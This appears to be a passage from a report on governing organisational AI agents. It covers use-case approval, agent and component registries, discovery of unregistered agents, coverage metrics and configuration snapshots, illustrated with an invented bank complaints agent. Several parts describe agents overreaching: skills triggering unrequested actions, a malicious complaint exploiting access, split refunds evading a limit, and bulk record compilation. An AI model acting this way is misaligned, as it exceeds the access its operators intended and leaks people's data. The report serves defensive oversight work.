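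The last proposal is to limit what an agent may do while following a particular skill. Wu and colleagues tried this with 95 skills that their system had flagged for triggering actions the user's task didn't call for. They rewrote each skill so that those actions would run only if the task called for them. Cases of overreach fell from 472 to 54, and all 249 legitimate test tasks still worked. When they deleted the actions instead, only 144 of those tasks worked.

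Even so, 13 of the 95 skills overreached, in some cases because the agent overlooked the new condition among the surrounding text. Wu and colleagues had written these conditions into the instructions, so the model may not follow them, just as it may not follow a rule in the system prompt.

The harness can enforce a firmer limit. In Anthropic's software for building agents, for example, a developer can deny a tool outright, and no other permission setting overrides this. But the rule applies to the whole agent. If the company stopped the helpdesk agent from sending email, the company would be safe from the edited supplier skill, but the agent could no longer answer suppliers. Blocking email for that skill alone would be hard, because the model reads the skill's instructions together with everything else, and a tool call doesn't reliably show which instruction led to it. The company could instead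 run the supplier skill in a separate agent whose account has less access, though it would then have one more agent to keep track of.

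## Why the owner of a use case does not see the whole agent

The people who grant an agent's permissions or edit its skills usually see only their own part of it. The use-case owner is responsible for the agent's results, but the owner's information comes mostly from the approval file, which describes the business purpose and contains little about the agent itself.

### How a use case gets approved

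Kennesaw State University's *AI Use Case Review & Approval Process* (2026) sets out one such process in full:

1. The person proposing the use, called the originator, fills in a form. It asks for the tool's name, the problem it addresses, how staff will use it and what results they expect. The originator also ticks the kinds of confidential data involved, such as student or health records, and attaches documents such as a workflow diagram.
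2. An intake team checks that the form is complete.
3. A committee rates the tool's autonomy from 0 (fixed rules) to 4 (several agents acting autonomously, or physical reach). It also considers costs and risks such as privacy and bias.
4. The originator confirms that they have dealt with the committee's feedback.
5. The provost, a senior university executive, approves or rejects the proposal, or approves it with conditions such as extra security controls.
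6. Staff enter the decision in a log.

Companies often vary how much they review each AI use. *AI risk management needs a better model* (2026), from the consultancy BCG, describes a process in which the sponsoring team answers a short set of questions, each tied to a particular risk. Software then assigns the request to one of four tiers, depending on the possible harm, whether the company has seen a similar use before and whether it already has safeguards. In the lowest tier, the team can go ahead without waiting for approval, and the company just tracks the project in its inventory.

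In the earlier example of the bank's complaints agent, the file from month 0 might record that the agent sorts complaints, finds the relevant policies and handles personal data, and that the risk is low because staff make every decision. The file would name the head of complaints as owner and perhaps require staff to check a sample of the agent's work each week.

The file probably wouldn't list the agent's account, what that account can do in each system, the versions of the agent's tools and skills, or who administers them. The form in Kennesaw State's procedure has no fields for permissions, connections or skills, although an attached diagram might show some of them. These omissions are understandable because the committee is deciding whether the university should use AI for a purpose, often before anyone has configured the agent.

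### One agent, several uses

One agent can serve several use cases. Suppose the bank gives its complaints agent two more jobs. The product team wants a weekly report on the faults that customers mention, and the payments team wants the agent to refund wrongly charged fees of up to €50. These jobs add three permissions to the five the agent held in month 6. Each job has its own owner and its own file, which lists the access the job needs, a detail that many forms omit.

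| Use | Owner | Can read | Can write or send | Routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer complaints | Head of complaints | Complaint queue, policy library, customer records | Case system, external email | 6 |
| Report product faults | Head of product quality | Complaint queue | Shared reports folder | 1 |
| Refund wrong fees | Head of payments | Complaint queue, transaction history | Refund queue | 2 |
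| Whole agent | No single owner | All 4 sources | All 4 outlets | 16 |

All three files are accurate, and together they cover nine routes from a source to an outlet. But the bank's systems check only the agent's account, not which of its three jobs it is doing, so the agent can move data from any of its four sources to any of its four outlets. That makes 16 routes, seven of which aren't in any file. One leads from transaction history to external email, so a reply to one customer could include another customer's payments. The head of complaints never asked for access to transaction history, and the head of payments never asked for email. Another leads from customer records to a reports folder that hundreds of employees may be able to open.

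One use case can also need several agents. The bank might have a second agent translate complaints and a third check the replies. If the file names only the first, the owner of the use case could be responsible for a result that depends on agents they have never heard of.

Regulators have also found it hard to settle what each inventory entry should cover. In draft guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) asked financial firms for an inventory of "AI use cases, systems or models", according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. In its response, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, objected to using these terms interchangeably. It also asked whether several agents running on one system would need separate entries, which it feared could make the inventory unmanageable. MAS issued its guidelines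 in October 2026. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS would consult firms again in 2027 about further guidance on agentic AI.

### A file from the day of approval

The file describes the agent as it was, or as someone planned it, on the day of approval. On Kennesaw State's scale, the complaints agent would probably have started at level 1 (retrieving and analysing information). By month 6 it could be at level 3 (external action), because it can send email to customers.

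Approval procedures usually try to account for this. Kennesaw State requires a new submission or a modification request after any significant change to the tool's model, its functionality or the class of data it takes in. The committee also audits established uses periodically to check that they still match the approved level. But a resubmission happens only if someone knows about the change, knows the rule and considers the change significant. The administrator who let the complaints agent write to the case system in month 4 may never have seen the agent's file.

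Software can automate only part of this. According to ServiceNow's *Intake requests*, documentation for a product that companies use to manage AI proposals, the system recalculates the risk rating when someone updates the answers about use and purpose, which cover matters such as data sensitivity and autonomy. But a new permission in another system does not by itself change those answers, and an owner who thinks nothing has changed has no reason to update them.

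Some changes come from outside the organisation. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in June 2026 that suppliers may change the models behind their AI products without adequate notice. ASIFMA reports that its members share this concern.

### Records and rights that other teams hold

The head of complaints can probably see how many complaints are open and how quickly customers get a reply, but the agent's permissions, skills and logs are in other teams' systems. A login to all of them might not help much, because an owner who saw that the agent's account has the "contributor" role would still need to know what that role allows in that system.

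If the bank buys an agent, even its own engineers may know little about how it works. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* notes that a buyer gets limits on what the agent can do and some claims about how it behaves, but doesn't control the code, prompts or tests. GFMA (2026), a global trade association for financial firms, argues that cloud providers, model developers, integrators and banks can each see and fix different things.

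The owner often also lacks the authority to change the agent's access. In EY's *AI use case management*, the use-case owner determines an AI model's purpose, data sources and implementation goals. However, someone who chooses a data source doesn't necessarily control the permission to read it. The head of complaints has to ask the mail team to stop the agent from sending email. If they ask an administrator to remove the agent's access to the complaint queue, all three jobs stop, including two that belong to other people.

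An owner with administrator rights could ask for more access and then grant it, which is a good reason not to give the owner these rights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends extending an old organisational rule to agents: nobody should be able to both initiate and approve a consequential action. The head of complaints mainly lacks a warning before someone else extends the agent's access, and a way to object. A later section discusses whether one person should answer for everything the agent does.

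### Why organisations still assign owners to uses

Despite these gaps, one strong reason to assign an owner to each use is that the possible harm depends heavily on purpose. ASIFMA argues that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what happens if the AI fails. A simple model that affects clients may therefore be riskier than a complex internal tool. The complaints agent, for example, could use its email permission to send a fixed acknowledgement or to tell customers that the bank has rejected their claims, and a list of permissions would look the same in both cases.

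Legal duties often come with the use too. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally classes AI that screens job applicants as high-risk because of its purpose. A bank must handle complaints fairly whether a clerk or an agent writes the reply.

Only the business can judge whether many of an agent's results are acceptable. IMDA's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB, describes agents that follow the prescribed steps and stay within their authorisation but still produce unacceptable outcomes, such as hiring decisions skewed towards certain groups. In an example from Forrester, a user asks an agent to find the cheapest compliant cloud hosting, but the agent begins to give more weight to speed and recommends a provider that costs 40% more. An identity administrator would find nothing wrong, because the agent was allowed to do everything it did, but the user could see the problem immediately.

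Reviewing by use also lets an organisation concentrate on the uses that matter most. IBM Promontory's *AI Governance and Risk Management*, a consultancy's guide for banks, recommends that AI be "governed by use case, scaled by materiality". GFMA says business teams should be able to test and monitor some lower-risk uses themselves, without the specialists who oversee risk. The trade bodies represent firms that would pay for stricter rules, but the point about effort is fair, because time spent reviewing a tool that summarises meetings can't be spent reviewing one that issues refunds.

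The argument from purpose works less well for agents than for older kinds of AI. A model that returns a credit score can do little else, so a description of its use covers most of its risk. The complaints agent has the access it needs for all three jobs even when it is doing only one, and someone could write a malicious complaint to try to use that access for a purpose nobody proposed. Its owners can explain why the agent exists, whether its results are good enough and when it is no longer worth running. But their three files can't show what else it could do, so the bank needs another record for that.

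### Records of agents, components and accounts

One alternative is to keep a record for each agent. The consultancy Bain recommends treating an agent like an employee, with its own identity, credentials and job description. It proposes a central registry of all agents, including those still in development or on trial. Each entry would record the agent's permissions, level of autonomy, owner, lifecycle stage and the models it may use. Fadahunsi and Podebrad (2026), in *AI Agent Governance*, propose a similar "Agent Card" that also covers the agent's business purpose, its business and technical owners and the components it depends on. Both writers work for Google Cloud, which sells products for building such a registry.

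Fadahunsi and Podebrad would base an agent's risk rating mainly on what it may disclose and which transactions it can carry out, rather than on what it can read. But as the complaints agent's history showed, what an agent can read determines what it could leak through an outlet added later. A full entry for this agent would list all eight permissions together, so a reviewer could find the seven routes missing from the use-case files.

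Dubey (2026), in *Your Agents Are Code. Stop Governing Them Like Documents*, argues that the agent is the wrong thing to govern. People rename agents, copy them and abandon them when they change teams, while the same few skills and tool connections recur. If a company assigns an owner to each skill, the skill still has an owner whatever happens to the agents that load it. Even unregistered agents are built from such components. Dubey also says that approving a use case misses a tool connection that someone swaps in three weeks later.

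Companies can already keep skills in a code repository, which stores versions of files. But Dubey argues that a repository doesn't show that five agents use a skill, or which of them broke after an edit. He wants something closer to a package registry, which programmers use to find out which software depends on which component. In the earlier example of the supplier skill, such a registry could have warned the skill's author about the other four agents.

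Dubey's article appears on the website of Atlan, which sells data catalogues, products similar to the registry he recommends. He draws on experience with his own organisation's agents but gives no measurements from it. His claim that the parts "hold still" is only partly true. Skills and tools may outlast an agent, but their contents change, as Ameur and colleagues found when they compared releases of public tool servers. A component record therefore has to track versions as well as names.

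It also can't supply limits that the components' authors never wrote down. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 files of instructions and context for agents, which found that only 14.5% specified security and governance constraints.

A third option is to keep a record for each identity, meaning each account an agent uses, as Microsoft's Entra directory does. Forrester thinks the big cloud suppliers have an advantage here because they already run many companies' identity directories. If the directory also enforces a permission, its record of that permission is likely to be more current than a form. However, Forrester points out that this control covers what an agent can access, "not what it does with authorized access".

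An account record also reveals little about an agent that acts with each user's access rights. Braintree's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* (2026), an article from a technology supplier, describes agents that answer questions from a company's SharePoint document sites and show each user only the content that user may open. But if someone has shared a site containing salary data with the whole company, the agent will answer salary questions for everyone. The excessive access comes from the site's sharing settings, so the agent's account record would not show it.

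The table shows which records would reflect four later changes to the complaints agent.

| Change | Use-case file | Agent record | Component record | Account record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An administrator lets it read loan files | If someone updates the file | If someone updates the record | Only if this needs a new tool | Yes |
| The email tool's publisher adds attachments | No | Not if it lists only the tool's name | Yes, with the agents affected | No |
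| Another department copies the agent | Only if the department proposes a new use | Only if someone registers the copy | Yes, if the copy uses registered parts | Only if the copy gets its own account |
| The bank cancels the product report | Yes | If it lists the agent's uses | No | No |

The last row matters when someone tries to remove access. After the report ends, the agent no longer needs the reports folder, but it still needs the complaint queue for its other two jobs. The account record shows both permissions but not which job each was for. An administrator with only that record would probably leave both in place.

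Records can also be organised around decisions. In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, Coney proposes recording which AI systems may make decisions, who reviews and approves their outputs, and how the firm documents this. For the complaints agent, this would show who checks refunds, but the route from transaction history to email would be easy to miss because no one decided that the agent should use it.

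### When safe parts combine unsafely

The main objection to keeping records only by component is that tools, like permissions, can be dangerous in combination even if each is safe alone. The bank may approve a transaction-history tool for its fraud agent, which can't send anything outside the bank, and an email tool for a newsletter agent, which has no access to customer records. Neither approval covers an agent with both tools, which could email customers' transaction histories outside the bank.

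Checking every combination in advance would take too long. A library of 60 tools and skills contains 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs, most of which no agent will use. The complaints agent's eight permissions make only 28 pairs, and 16 of these join a source to an outlet. A reviewer could check those 16 in an afternoon, but would first need a record of the agent's permissions.

Dubey describes a milder conflict in his own organisation, which pushed a company-wide instruction file to every employee's machine and overwrote the instructions employees had written for their own agents. The system gave no warning because it had no record that the two files were competing for the same place. Dubey concludes that a registry also needs rules about which instructions take precedence. Such rules would help with conflicts between files, but they wouldn't show whether an agent should be able to read transactions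 and send email.

Separate agents can together cause the same problem, so a perfect record for each agent would still miss some of it. In one of Forrester's examples, a company limits itself to one message per customer per day. Five agents each handle a different product line and obey the limit, but a customer still receives five messages. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general case, in which two agents stay within their permissions but together break one of the organisation's rules. It concludes that governance has to cover the organisation rather than each agent. For similar reasons, IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually.

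Even one agent with one permission can do this over time. Forrester describes a support agent that is allowed to look up individual customers. It retrieves 200 records one by one and compiles them into a database, a bulk export that no employee is allowed to make. The permission and any record of it were correct. Preventing this requires a control that keeps count while the agent runs. Forrester describes one approach that ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice. The bank could similarly tie refunds to complaint numbers, so that its agent couldn't get around the €50 limit by splitting a €200 refund into four.

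The bank could keep both kinds of record. Each use-case file would name the agent, and the agent's own entry would list its uses, accounts and component versions. When the payments team asked for transaction history, the administrator would see that the agent can already send email, and could ask the head of complaints before granting the request. This only works for agents the bank knows about, and employees can now build a simple agent in an afternoon.

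## Finding agents and keeping an inventory of them

An organisation can build its inventory by asking people to declare their agents, usually on a form, or by compiling a list from the traces that agents leave in sign-in records, network traffic, tool-call logs, cloud accounts and code. People can declare an agent's purpose and owner, which logs rarely show. Traces can reveal agents that nobody declared, but only in places where the organisation collects them.

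### Declared and derived lists

An inventory that relies on people declaring their agents tends to miss the ones that most need checking, because people who skip the approval process also don't declare their agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn. Of those who used AI at work, 78% brought their own tools, and 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. The survey asked about AI tools in general, not agents, and Microsoft sells such tools.

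Each source for a derived list has gaps of its own:

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-in records | Accounts that agents use and the systems they enter | Agents that use a person's login |
| Network traffic | Connections to AI suppliers | Which program made the connection; laptops outside the company network; models that run on the laptop itself |
| Tool-call logs | Actions that pass through a monitored server | Agents that reach the system another way |
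| Cloud accounts | Agents on the company's hosting platforms | Agents on laptops or inside purchased software |
| Code | Instructions, tools and planned connections | Whether the agent is running; agents built outside the company's repositories |

Some "automatic" registration still depends on developers declaring their agents. According to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, Google's registry lists agents by default if they run on its dedicated agent platform. On two of Google's general hosting services, the developer has to mark the program as an agent when deploying it, and an unmarked agent can run without appearing in the registry.

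### From traces to agents

A search for agents has five steps: collecting traces, setting aside those left by ordinary software, matching the rest to agents, comparing those agents with the register, and finding an owner for each agent the register lacks. In an invented example, a bank's search finds seven traces in a week. Here, "runtime" means the hosted environment where an agent runs.

| Source | Trace | Identifiers |
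| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | An agent definition with five tools | Runtime R-12 |
| Cloud account | A runtime that started in March | Runtime R-12, account A-117 |
| Sign-in record | Daily sign-ins to the mail and case systems | Account A-117 |
| Tool-call log | 640 emails sent | Account A-117 |
| Cloud account | A runtime with no matching code | Runtime R-31, account A-204 |
| Laptop | A script that contacts an AI supplier and runs commands | User U-58 |
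| Customer records log | 400 lookups in one hour | User U-58 |

The first four traces belong to the complaints agent from the earlier examples. No identifier appears in all four, but the cloud record links the runtime named in the code to the account in the two logs. R-31 needs an investigation because something is running with a working account and nobody knows what its instructions are. The last two traces have only a person in common, and either the script or the employee may have made the 400 lookups.

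A search for agents may merge two that share an account, hiding one of them, or list an agent twice if it has two accounts. Ping Identity's *Agent Governance*, documentation for an identity management product, tells administrators to write rules for matching imported agents to existing identities, and warns of duplicates without them. Its sample rule looks for identical names, so it would not recognise an agent that has different names on two platforms.

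The bank also has to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft's security product Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one. In Microsoft's example, a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer has one entry. If the same developer ran it on two computers, there would be two entries. Another product may count each runtime separately, so adding the two products' totals would give a meaningless number.

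Once the bank has found an unregistered agent and its owner, it can retire the agent, replace it or register it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unapproved IT systems in which organisations took all three routes. They also use a simple model to show why a company has to keep searching. Agents can create scripts, tool servers and other agents, and some of these can create more. If unapproved items produce new ones equal to 10% of their number each month and the company retires 5%, the number grows by at least 5% a month, even if employees add none.

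If the company retires 15% instead, the growth stops. But if each employee also adds 0.5 items a month, the stock still settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. These values are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often such items reproduce without a person involved.

### What an entry needs

An entry is useful if it helps someone answer the five visibility questions from the first section.

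| Question | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Which agents exist? | Unique identifier, location, status, date last seen, link to the trace that revealed it |
| What can each one reach now? | Accounts and their permissions, tools, skills, data sources, agents it can call, people who can use it, whose rights it uses |
| What has changed since approval? | The approved baseline, and the current versions of the model, instructions, skills and tools |
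| Who allowed each change? | Approver, date and request for each change |
| Who can reverse it? | Technical owner, administrator of each connected system, person who can stop the agent |

The entry should also list the agent's use cases and their owners. Software can fill in many of the technical fields, but people usually have to supply the purpose, the business owner and the reason for an approval. Answering the third question also requires a history of past states, which the next section covers.

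In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) asked practitioners what they need in order to understand their companies' agents. They interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other specialists at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

The paper reports a "near-universal consensus" among practitioners that an inventory has to come first, showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. It doesn't say how many of the ten practitioners agreed. The survey results it reports concern other measures, so the consensus on inventories comes from a handful of people who work in governance. Of the executives surveyed, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1%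 said the same of audit trails.

Like Fadahunsi and Podebrad, the interviewees wanted each agent to have an "agent card", similar to a nutrition label. The card would name the agent's owner and developer, and describe its inputs, outputs, abilities, expected behaviour, autonomy and risk assessment. It would also list the tools and other systems the agent interacts with, and give evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. They wanted this evidence because agents often run with their creator's access. One interviewee in healthcare noted that an agent built by someone with access to patient records could reveal them to colleagues who lack that access.

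Elsayed and Jones made one sample card, for a security monitoring agent. They suggest that software should generate cards from the agent platforms and keep them current, but they report no test of whether the cards are accurate or help anyone find a problem.

### Treating the population as something to measure

Oswal and Cadeddu describe a company's agent population as "a fact to be measured". They would search code, deployment records and network behaviour for agents, then look for disagreements between these sources. They are much more concerned about a running program with a credential and no known code, such as R-31, than about an agent that exists only in code and never runs, which they don't consider a governance problem.

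This part of their design is mostly a proposal. They have built and tested a library that scans code for agents, but their running product doesn't use it. The product has another kind of discovery, running in a small number of private pilots. Agents must request permission from a control service before they act. If an agent requests an action the service has no definition for, the service refuses it and records the action's name, and an operator can then decide whether to define it. The service keeps one row per type of action, since an agent that retries after each refusal could otherwise fill the log.

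This method can show when a known agent tries something new, but it can't find an agent that never contacts the service. Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured results from the pilots.

They do describe a fault in one of their components, which was meant to verify records but showed a "ready" status for fifty days while verifying nothing. Any discovery tool could fail in a similar way, such as a broken agent scanner that shows "no new agents" every week. The bank could check for this by running a harmless, unregistered test agent and seeing whether the scanner detects it.

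### Letting the inventory decide what may run

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose an inventory that controls the agents it lists. An agent without the status "Validated" cannot run, even if someone has already deployed it. Their process has four phases:

1. **Discovery.** Software scans the agents' configuration files on a schedule and after every change to them. It records the model, tools, a checksum of the instructions and any other agents the agent relies on.
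2. **Registration.** The agent gets an identifier, a risk tier and a place on a map of dependencies. If it relies on something unregistered, a person has to review it.
3. **Validation.** The agent has to pass tests before it can run anywhere beyond development.
4. **Monitoring.** The system can withdraw the agent's status without waiting for a person, for example if its reasoning changes or an agent it relies on fails.

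Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrated the design only in a simulation with 17 invented agents and synthetic data. They made a trade-execution agent fail its test, and the system blocked the six agents that relied on it, directly or through others. The other ten kept their validated status. They prove that the blocking rule guarantees this result, so the simulation mainly shows that the program follows the rule. The simulation didn't test discovery, because all 17 agents were in the inventory from the start.

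Discovery starts from configuration files, so it would miss the script on the employee's laptop. The script also wouldn't check the inventory before running. The bank could enforce the rule in systems it controls, for example by refusing to issue credentials to agents that aren't validated. The inventory's design could also cause outages. When a supplier changes a model, the system suspends each agent that uses the model until that agent passes the tests again. If the bank used one model for most of its agents, those agents could all stop at once.

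The risk tiers have a weakness too, because an agent can gain a risky tool without its score rising. The score is 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × a tool score, where impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the tool score is capped at 20. One agent in the simulation has 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Its score is 0.6 × 2 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which puts it in the lowest tier. If someone then lets it send email, it could send out data from 60 sources. Its score would still be 9.2 unless someone also raised the impact or autonomy rating, because its tool score is already at the maximum.

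*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a similar design on Amazon's cloud, in which each agent starts as a draft in the registry and is promoted only if its test scores are good enough.

There is little evidence on how much any inventory reduces harm. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated hospitals with no governance, with only a registry, and with two fuller sets of controls. The fullest set reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance, but the results depend on the probability they assumed for each event and the detection rate they assumed for each approach.

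### How three current products build the list

Amazon's cloud business AWS released its Agent Registry for general use in August 2026. Users can create a record by writing it by hand, importing it from a web address or letting the registry detect the agent (AWS, 2026). Automatic detection covers all of a company's AWS accounts, but finds only two types of resource, the runtimes and gateways of AWS's own agent service. A company that uses several AWS regions needs a separate registry in each, with detection set up there too.

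According to AWS, each detected record links back to its source and shows the agent's address, protocol and identity, if any. The registry can't distinguish an agent from a tool server that runs in the same kind of environment, so it labels both as agents until someone corrects the record. The registry also leaves out some access settings, such as which programs may call the agent. A reviewer would have to follow the link to the agent's account to find out what the agent can reach.

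New records need approval unless the company turns on automatic approval. This approval determines whether colleagues can find the agent in the registry, unlike the validated status in Narayanan and Nagaraj's design. The agent already exists by the time the registry detects it.

Okta, which sells identity management software, looks for agents in three places. Its *AI agent discovery* describes finding agents and tool servers on employees' computers by connecting to security software there. Other connections import agents from platforms such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio, along with their owners and permissions. A browser plugin records when an employee gives an outside AI app access to a company account.

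Microsoft lists its own agents and those from other platforms in one registry for administrators. An early version of the registry's sync feature imports agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, but an administrator has to start each sync. The connections need considerable access. For Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asks for a key that can run and delete agents as well as list them. Anyone who stole that key could do the same, so the inventory should also include the accounts it uses to connect to other platforms.

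### Coverage and what it can hide

The usual measure of an inventory's completeness is coverage:

Coverage = agents both observed and registered ÷ agents observed

*AGL-1* (2026), a framework for AI governance, includes inventory coverage in the minimum evidence a company should collect. If the bank's sensors detect 120 agents and 108 of them are in the register, its coverage is 108 ÷ 120 = 90%.

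However, the bank has no sensors on laptops or in purchased software. Suppose 70 unregistered agents run on laptops, and ten registered ones run in purchased software. The bank then has 120 + 70 + 10 = 200 running agents, of which 118, or 59%, are registered. If it installs a laptop sensor that finds 50 of the 70, its coverage falls sharply:

| | Before the laptop sensor | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
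| Agents observed | 120 | 170 |
| Observed and registered | 108 | 108 |
| Coverage | 90% | 64% |
| Share of all 200 agents that are registered | 59% | 59% |

The bank now knows more about its agents, but it looks worse on this measure. A manager with a coverage target would have a reason not to buy the sensor. It would help to report coverage separately for each place, such as each cloud platform and the company's laptops, and to list the places without sensors.

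The bank could try to estimate the number of unseen agents with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Treating the register and the sensors as two independent samples gives 120 × 118 ÷ 108 ≈ 131 agents in total. The true number in this example is 200. The estimate is too low because agents on official platforms are more likely both to be registered and to be detected by a sensor, so the samples aren't independent.

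Vendors' figures have a similar problem. Canale and Soulis quote a seller of discovery tools as saying that security teams see "roughly a third of their organization's real AI footprint". The figure comes from the seller's own customers, and the "real" footprint can include only the AI that its tools could find.

Coverage also gives every agent equal weight. The 12 observed agents missing from the register might only summarise meetings, or one of them might issue refunds. An agent also counts as registered even if its entry still lists last year's permissions.

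### Agents inside purchased software

A supplier may add an agent to software that the company already uses. If the agent runs in the supplier's cloud, it leaves no trace on employees' computers, and the company can't scan its code. Some suppliers, such as Google Cloud, automatically list the built-in agents in products such as Google Workspace.

Connections like Okta's and Microsoft's cover only a few large platforms. For agents on other platforms, Ping Identity lets a company import a list from a file. This part of the inventory therefore includes only the agents that a supplier or employee declares. The company could use its contracts to require suppliers to report new agents. It could also check which accounts and keys it has given each supplier, to limit what an undeclared agent could reach in the company's other systems.

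### Agents on staff laptops

Lists of installed software miss small agents, because a script of a few dozen lines has no installer. Searching for typical agent behaviour, such as keeping an outside connection open and running commands, causes false alarms because ordinary programming tools do this too. Canale and Soulis describe "behavioural twins", two copies of the same program, one of which contacts an AI model while the other contacts an unrelated service. A detector that looks only at their behaviour has to flag both or neither.

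Their own detector, for Windows computers, also checks which service the program contacts and combines this with configuration files, installed software and records of programs that have run. They tested it five times on one computer with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary tasks. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin, whereas the detector flagged none and found every agent in most runs.

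In separate timing tests, the detector detected an agent that runs intermittently in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would still miss that agent about 4% of the time ((2/3)⁸). Repeated scans don't help with a script that runs once for a few seconds. The detector also misses agents in a Linux environment inside Windows. Because the test was small and used artificial agents, it is better evidence of what such a detector misses than of how well it would work in a company.

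Commercial products also have limits. Microsoft says Defender recognises more than 20 kinds of local agent on Windows and macOS, but these would not include a script that an employee had recently written. Defender covers only devices that the company has enrolled, and Microsoft says the feature does not assess local agents' security settings or raise alerts about them. Ping Identity does not yet support desktop agents but plans to.

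### Agents that use a person's login

Logs show only the employee whose login an agent uses, so finding the agent requires other evidence. Okta's browser plugin can help when the employee connects an AI app through OAuth, because it records the app, the user and the access granted. But the method described in Okta's *Discover shadow AI agents using the SAM plugin* covers only browsers that the company manages. The plugin may also have no new grant to record if an agent reuses a password or key already stored on the computer.

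Defender finds local agents on devices and links each one to its user and to the resources that user can access. These links show what the agent might reach, but not whether the agent or the user opened a particular file.

In the earlier example, the bank could compare the times when the script ran with the times of the 400 customer lookups. If they match, the script probably made the lookups, though the employee may have made some of them. If the bank keeps the script, it can give the script its own account and block it from using the employee's login. The script's later lookups would then appear under its own name.

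## Recording changes and deciding which need fresh approval

An inventory describes agents as they are now, but someone investigating an incident needs to know what an agent could do on the day it acted. Suppose a customer tells the bank in month 10 that the complaints agent emailed them a list of another customer's payments in month 8. In month 9, the bank moved refunds to a different agent and withdrew the complaints agent's access to transaction history. The current inventory shows that the complaints agent can't read payments, so an investigator who relied on it might conclude that an employee sent the list.

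A tool-call log could show that an agent sent an email, but not what else it could have sent, which limits applied at the time or who had lifted any others. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes software for recording agents' work, lists four questions that follow every incident: what the agent did, whether anyone can trust the record, whether anyone can inspect or reproduce the run later, and what changed and what that change affected.

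### Snapshots, baselines and change records

To answer the investigator, the bank needs a history of the agent's configuration. It can build one in five steps:

1. Take a snapshot of every part of the configuration, with its version.
2. When someone approves the configuration as a whole, store that snapshot as the baseline.
3. Record each later change with its time, author and approver.
4. Compare the running configuration with the baseline regularly.
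5. To rebuild a past state, start from the last snapshot before that date and apply the recorded changes in order.

A snapshot at time t has one entry for each part of the configuration:

S(t) = (model, instructions, skills, tools, permissions, memory, limits)

Each entry needs a version number or a checksum, and usually a copy of the content too, because a checksum can show that the instructions changed but not how they changed.

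Suppose the bank reviewed the complaints agent in month 6, kept its five permissions and limited its email tool to a fixed acknowledgement. It stored this state, S(6), as the baseline. The investigator compares it with the state on the day of the email:

| Part | Baseline, month 6 | Day of the email, month 8 | Who made the change | Who approved it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Version 5 | Version 5 | No recorded change | – |
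| Instructions | Version 12 | Version 15, which adds refunds and fault reports | Building team | Payments and product teams |
| Skills | Complaint replies, version 3 | Version 4, which tells the agent to explain disputed fees | Skill's author | A colleague in complaints |
| Tools | Email tool 2.1 | Email tool 2.2, which accepts attachments | The tool's publisher | Nobody |
| Permissions | 5 | 8, including transaction history | Administrators | Payments and product teams |
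| Memory | Empty | 214 notes | The agent | Nobody |
| Limits | Email sends only a fixed acknowledgement | Email sends any text | Mail team | Head of complaints |

Six of the seven parts differ from the baseline. Two of the differences together explain how the agent could have disclosed the payments. It had gained access to transaction history, which let it read the payments, and it could write its own emails instead of sending the fixed acknowledgement. Neither change alone would have allowed the disclosure. Different people approved the two changes, and nobody approved the combination.

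The bank can also use the change record to work out which emails could contain leaked payments. If the mail team lifted the limit on the 3rd of month 8 and an administrator withdrew access to transaction history on the 10th of month 9, the bank only has to check emails sent between those dates.

Snapshots and change records each catch changes that the other can miss. A nightly snapshot would miss a permission that an administrator granted at 10am and removed at 4pm, while a change record would miss anything that a system failed to log. If the bank rebuilds last night's state from the change record and the result doesn't match last night's snapshot, the record is missing a change.

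*KYA* (2026) describes its authors' own software for overseeing agents, which automates part of this. The software computes a checksum over 18 chosen fields, including the system prompt, tools, model and access level. When the checksum changes, the software lists the differences and prompts an operator to review them. For each snapshot, it stores both when the change happened and when the system recorded it, which helps in working out who is responsible. If the mail team lifted the email limit on the 3rd but the system only recorded the change on the 9th, a manager who checked on the 5th could not have known about it.

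An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the history. In *KYA*'s design, each log entry carries a code computed from its own content, the previous entry's code and a secret key, so the entries form a chain. Anyone who alters an old entry without the key breaks the chain from that point on. But someone with the key could still forge a chain, and the paper leaves preventing this to future work.

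### What an investigator can recover without planned snapshots

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested how much an agent's ordinary files reveal about its past. They had OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's own machine, carry out a series of actions. They saved an image of the disk after each action and compared successive images to see which files had changed.

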